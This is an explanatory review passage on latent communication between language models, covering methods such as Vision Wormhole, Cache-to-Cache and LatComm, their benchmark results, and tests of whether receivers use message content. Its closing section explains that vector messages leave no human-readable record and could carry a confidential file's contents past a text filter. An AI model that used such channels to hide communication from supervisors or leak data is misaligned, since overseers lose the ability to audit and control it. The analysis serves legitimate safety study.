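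Two copies of the same model can exchange caches directly, but different models cannot. They may split the same sentence into different tokens, so the fifth vector in one model can belong to a different word from the fifth in the other. They may also have different numbers of layers and vectors of different lengths, and padding would fix only the lengths. Even when all the sizes match, the numbers can have different meanings, as *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes.

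Some recent models differ in the kind of internal state they store. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes models that keep compressed vectors for each token, a single running state for the whole text, or an index for finding relevant tokens. Each kind needs its own translation method.

### Vision Wormhole: sending a message as an image

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Wormhole*, avoid the cache by using models that accept images. Such a model has a vision network that turns an image into a row of vectors and places them among the vectors for words. The model has therefore already learned to use vectors that do not stand for any word. A message takes five steps:

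1. The sender reads its instructions and any earlier messages. Instead of writing an answer, it takes its last hidden state, rescales it to the usual length of a word vector and feeds it back in as the next input. It repeats this a fixed number of times, 1,024 in training.
2. An encoder compresses the resulting vectors into a message of 1,026 vectors with 512 numbers each. Learned queries collect the information by attention, so the size of the message is always the same.
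3. A linear map with a shift converts the message into a common reference space, which is the code of one chosen model.
4. Another such map converts it into the receiver's code.
5. The receiver's decoder turns the message into 256 vectors Δ, adjusts their number to what the receiver expects for an image, and adds them to the vectors X̄ of a fixed dummy image:

X = X̄ + g · Resample(Δ)

The decoder also computes g, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the message. Even compressed, a message takes up about 1 megabyte at 16 bits per number, far more than a page of text.

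The language models stay frozen, and training changes only each model's encoder and decoder, together called a codec. Each codec trains with only its own model. The model first reads a text normally, then receives the same text through the codec as an "image". The codec learns to reproduce the hidden state and next-token probabilities that the model had after the normal reading. The standard version draws on 3,000 texts, but training runs for 400 steps with two texts each, so it can use at most 800 of them. Liu and colleagues then fit the maps on 300 anchor texts that all the models have encoded.

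Like HEAL's newcomers, a model can therefore learn to communicate without gradients from its future partners. Its developers need only the reference model's anchor messages. Because all messages pass through the common space, each new model needs one codec and two maps, however many partners it has.

### Results against text

Liu and colleagues tested four small models with 1.6 to 4 billion weights: Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3, SmolVLM2 and LFM2.5-VL. They formed six teams, five with two of the models and one with all four. In each team, a planner, a critic and a refiner worked on a problem in turn, and a judge wrote the final answer. The comparison teams had the same models and roles but exchanged text.

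Across nine problem sets, Vision Wormhole raised accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points and was 1.69 times as fast. It was faster in 47 of the 54 combinations of team and problem set, and both faster and more accurate in 36. The table shows two teams' accuracy in percent.

| Problems | Gemma and Qwen, text | Gemma and Qwen, vectors | SmolVLM2 and Qwen, text | SmolVLM2 and Qwen, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
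| School maths (GSM8K) | 80.8 | 76.2 | 64.3 | 74.8 |
| Easier science (ARC-Easy) | 93.4 | 92.4 | 88.6 | 92.3 |
| Harder science (ARC-Challenge) | 86.0 | 82.1 | 78.2 | 81.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.8 | 39.9 | 32.3 | 37.9 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 53.3 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 47.0 |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 50.5 | 51.3 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval-Plus) | 40.9 | 37.2 | 31.1 | 40.9 |
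| Maths competition, 2024 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 13.3 | 23.3 |
| Maths competition, 2025 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 23.3 |

The team with SmolVLM2 did better with vectors on every set. Gemma and Qwen did better with text on five of the nine. Their average still rose from 52.7 with text to 54.5 with vectors, but only because of the two maths competitions, which have 30 problems each. Without those, the average is 62.1 with text and 61.0 with vectors. The teams may differ because SmolVLM2 writes less useful messages than Gemma, so less is lost by replacing them.

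The gain in speed also depends on the problems. On the 2024 maths competition, where text messages could run to 20,000 tokens, the Gemma and Qwen team's time per problem fell from 1,314 to 386 seconds. On school maths it hardly changed. Limiting text messages to 256 tokens only lowered this team's accuracy on school maths from 80.5% to 79.3%, so part of the speed advantage might disappear against teams that write briefly. Across all six teams, though, vectors were still more accurate on a sample of school maths problems, at 77.0%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary text messages and 66.3% for short ones.

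Two other experiments support using the image input. In one, the sender wrote text and the receiver got a picture of it. This was less accurate than Vision Wormhole on all nine sets of problems, so Vision Wormhole's results are not simply due to using images. In the other, Qwen received the vectors in place of text tokens rather than image tokens, and its accuracy on school maths fell from 75.8% to 60.2%.

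Vision Wormhole is less good at passing on exact facts. One copy of Gemma read a list of questions and answers and sent a message about the list to a second copy, which had to pick the right answer to one of the questions. The table shows how often the second copy picked correctly.

| Other entries in the list | Text | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 89% |
| 1 | 91% | 64% |
| 4 | 67% | 53% |
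| 16 | 18% | 34% |
| 64 | 3% | 27% |

Text worked better than vectors for short lists. For long lists, the sender could not fit every entry in its 256-token limit, while the vectors kept at least some information about each entry. The codec's errors on short lists may come from its training, which only requires it to reproduce the model's state at the end of a text. It can do that without keeping every detail.

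### Cache-to-Cache: a bridge for each pair

Cache-to-Cache, the method of Fu and colleagues, connects one sender directly to one receiver. Both models read the same question. The method matches each of the receiver's tokens to the sender's token that covers most of the same text. It pairs the layers from the last one backwards. A network called a fuser then changes the receiver's cache:

C′ₙ = Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₖ)

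Here Cₙ holds the receiver's keys and values in layer n, Sₖ holds the sender's in the matching layer, and F is the fuser. A learned switch decides for each layer whether to make the change. Both language models stay frozen, and the fuser learns from the receiver's errors on 500,000 examples from a general training set. For a receiver with 596 million weights, the fuser had 478 million.

The sender's cache helps only when it is combined with the receiver's own. When Fu and colleagues replaced the receiver's cache with the translated one, average accuracy on four sets of questions fell to 20.7%, compared with 37.0% for the receiver alone. Replacement also lowered accuracy in *Think Before You Speak* (2026), which mixes the caches of two Qwen3 models without any training. On science questions, the receiver scored 87.8% alone, 83.6% with the sender's cache in place of its own, and up to 92.0%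 with a mixture. The sender alone also scored 92.0%, so mixing the caches was no more accurate than using the sender by itself.

Fu and colleagues' main experiments used Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, Cache-to-Cache raised the receiver's average accuracy from 37.0% to 48.0%, compared with 42.6% when the sender wrote text. In a test with the roles reversed, the receiver scored 38.4% alone, 32.1% with text and 43.5% with Cache-to-Cache.

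Another of their tests shows how much of the improvement comes from the sender:

| What the receiver gets | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.0% |
| Text from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6% |
| Extra training of its own weights, no sender | 41.5% |
| Cache from a copy of itself, through a trained fuser | 46.4% |
| Cache from Qwen2.5-0.5B, through a trained fuser | 48.0% |

The copy had no knowledge that the receiver lacked, yet it provided 9.4 of the 11 points. The fuser therefore seems to work mainly as extra trained capacity, and using a different model adds only about 1.6 points.

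### Newer methods for different model families

Some experiments use receivers that cannot see what the sender sees, as in a mixed team. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, first measured how much of a cache such a receiver needs. They sent caches between copies of Qwen3-4B, keeping only some of the 288 groups of keys and values. When the receiver could read the question, it scored 88.3% on school maths with ten groups and 91.7% with all 288. When it could not, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups. In tests where both models see the question, the message therefore needs to carry little information.

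Their method trains an adapter for each ordered pair of models. The adapter first learns to turn the sender's cache into the one the receiver would have computed from the same text. It then trains on the receiver's answers, half the time with the question hidden. The table shows accuracy in percent for messages from Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B, two models from different companies. The second training stage used problems like those in the first three columns.

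| | School maths | Harder maths | Science | General knowledge | Medicine | Everyday science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Receiver sees the question** | | | | | | |
| No message | 82 | 44 | 89 | 65 | 48 | 88 |
| Text | 72 | 46 | 78 | 66 | 54 | 75 |
| Cache-to-Cache | 52 | 27 | 83 | 67 | 58 | 73 |
| Trained adapter | 90 | 80 | 91 | 75 | 62 | 84 |
| **Receiver does not see it** | | | | | | |
| Text | 62 | 35 | 75 | 61 | 52 | 75 |
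| Cache-to-Cache | 3 | 3 | 32 | 28 | 26 | 32 |
| Trained adapter | 65 | 54 | 77 | 56 | 41 | 73 |

When the receiver depended on the message, the adapter did better than text only on the kinds of problem it was trained on. Text did better on the other three kinds, and it needs no training for a new subject.

Cache-to-Cache looks much worse here than in its developers' own tests. It also did worse than text in 34 of 36 comparisons between Qwen3 models that could both see the question. Longer text messages probably explain part of this. They averaged about 1,000 tokens in these tests, compared with 80 in Fu and colleagues' timing test, so the sender could work through most of a problem in writing.

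Chen and colleagues also tested a team of three models. Two each read one document, and the third later received a question that required both. With 8-billion-weight senders and a 4-billion-weight receiver, the team answered 56% of questions exactly right when the senders passed on caches. The receiver answered 24% exactly right when the senders forwarded their documents as text, and 36% when it had all the documents from the start. The caches probably contained no more evidence than the text, since they came from the same documents. The adapter had trained on 20,000 examples of this task, while the receiver had no such training in the other two conditions, so the comparison favours the caches.

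*LatComm* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included a control for this effect. The sender compresses a document into a fixed-size packet before anyone asks a question about it, and the receiver attends to the packet at selected layers. Both models stay frozen, and training changes only the compressors, the readers and the gates that weight each part of the packet. In the control, the receiver gets the same packet for every document, so it carries no information about any of them.

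| What the receiver gets | Familiar question sets | New question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 39.6% | 36.4% |
| Same packet every time | 60.3% | 43.4% |
| Packet made from the document | 65.4% | 49.8% |
| Full document as text, no training | 51.4% | 65.1% |

On familiar question sets, the packet seems to beat the full text, but the meaningless packet also produces most of the gain over having no document. The document's content adds about 5 points. On new question sets, it adds 6, and the full text does much better than the packet. These results are for two Qwen models, though the method can also connect models from different families. Its main advantage is that it reduces computation. On a set of long articles with many questions each, the receiver processed 57 times less input and answered three times as fast.

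*J-Comm* (2026) sent vectors from Qwen3-8B to Llama-3.2-3B, two models with different vocabularies. Of 198 graduate-level science questions, Llama answered an average of 40 correctly alone, 73 when it received text and 75 when it received vectors. It still answered 69 correctly when the researchers shuffled one component of the message between questions.

The methods differ in how much they send and in what a new model needs:

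| Method | What trains | Typical message |
|---|---|---|
| Text | nothing | 3–4 kilobytes |
| Vision Wormhole | a codec and two maps per model | about 1 megabyte |
| Cache-to-Cache | a fuser per ordered pair | grows with the text |
| Chen and colleagues' adapter | an adapter per ordered pair | 27–30 megabytes |
| LatComm | compressors, readers and gates per pair | 256–416 kilobytes |

Such sizes matter little between two models in one data centre, but they would be a burden on a radio link between robots.

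### Do receivers use the content?

The meaningless packet in LatComm shows why a higher score does not prove that a message informed the receiver. The shuffling test for reinforcement learning agents also applies here, with the receiver given a genuine message from a different problem. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) ran this test on three existing systems in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*

In the first experiment, the receiver needed information from the sender. The sender read four invented facts, each linking a random name to a random code word. The receiver saw only a code word and had to pick the right name from four. With LatentMAS, which passes caches between copies of one model, Qwen3-8B got all 500 questions right in each of three runs. With a cache made from irrelevant facts, it was right about a quarter of the time, as expected from guessing.

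Cache-to-Cache failed this test. With Qwen2.5-7B as the sender, the receiver answered 114, 114 and 117 of 500 questions correctly with the right cache, and 104, 111 and 126 with the wrong one. Given the facts as text, it got almost every question right. The released version therefore cannot be relied on to give a receiver new information. This doesn't contradict Fu and colleagues' results, because they trained their fuser only on inputs that both models could read.

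On ordinary test questions, which the receiver could read itself, the cache's content made little difference even with LatentMAS. Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% on school maths with either the right or the wrong cache. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but using one from another question lowered it by only 0.4, because the receiver had come to depend on having a normal cache, whatever it contained.

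Opposite effects can also offset each other in a team's overall score. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found that messages lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on school maths by only 1 point. Messages from other problems lowered it by 6.2 points, and replacing them with messages from the right problem recovered 5.2 of those points. On harder maths, messages raised accuracy by 15 points, but more than half of that gain remained when they came from the wrong problem.

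Vision Wormhole has passed only a partial version of this test. Liu and colleagues swapped messages between texts and measured how much the receiver's next-token probabilities differed from those it would have had after reading the right text. Swapping increased this difference from 0.23 to 0.51 for messages from Gemma to Qwen, and from 1.86 to 6.34 for messages from Qwen to Gemma, so the messages carry information about particular texts. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the swap with their problem-solving teams, so it is unclear how much of the 6-point gain depends on that information. All members of those teams could also read the problem, so they needed to communicate less than a scout and a capturer do.

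### Messages that people cannot read

When models communicate in text, people can check what they said. A log of the conversation contains everything that one model told the other, even if it leaves out much of what the sender computed. Cheng and colleagues point out that exchanging caches leaves no such record. If a team of models that exchange caches makes a mistake, an investigator can see the final answer but not which agent introduced the error or what the others had been told.

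*HyLaT* (2026), which combines text with vectors, collected 180 message vectors from each of five sets of tasks and reduced them to two dimensions. Vectors from the same set clustered together. The clusters show what kind of task a message belongs to but not what the message means, and the paper calls this evidence indirect.

LatComm's training suggests a more direct check. Its receiver first learns to write out the original document from the packet alone, so a person could later ask it for the same transcript. That person would still not know whether the transcript was complete, because the receiver might use information in the packet that it does not write down. Signed records of who sent a cache, which Liu and colleagues mention among recent security work, can help detect a forged message but not interpret a genuine one.

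Fu and colleagues suggest that unreadable messages could protect privacy, since models would not have to reveal their text. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) disagrees, because vectors can contain sensitive information even if people cannot read them. The results with invented facts support this objection, since a receiver with a suitable cache recovered the sender's private information every time. Sending vectors therefore hides the content from the people supervising the system but not from the receiving model.

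Language-model agents can differ in their tools and permissions, much as scouts and capturers differ in their actions. For example, one may be able to run code while another can only read files. The main experiments on Vision Wormhole, Cache-to-Cache and LatComm did not vary the models' tools. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* proposes a related test with programming teams, in which one agent would see the specification, another the source files and another the test results. In such a team, an agent with access to a confidential file could pass on the file's contents in a cache, where a filter that searches messages for confidential text would not find them.
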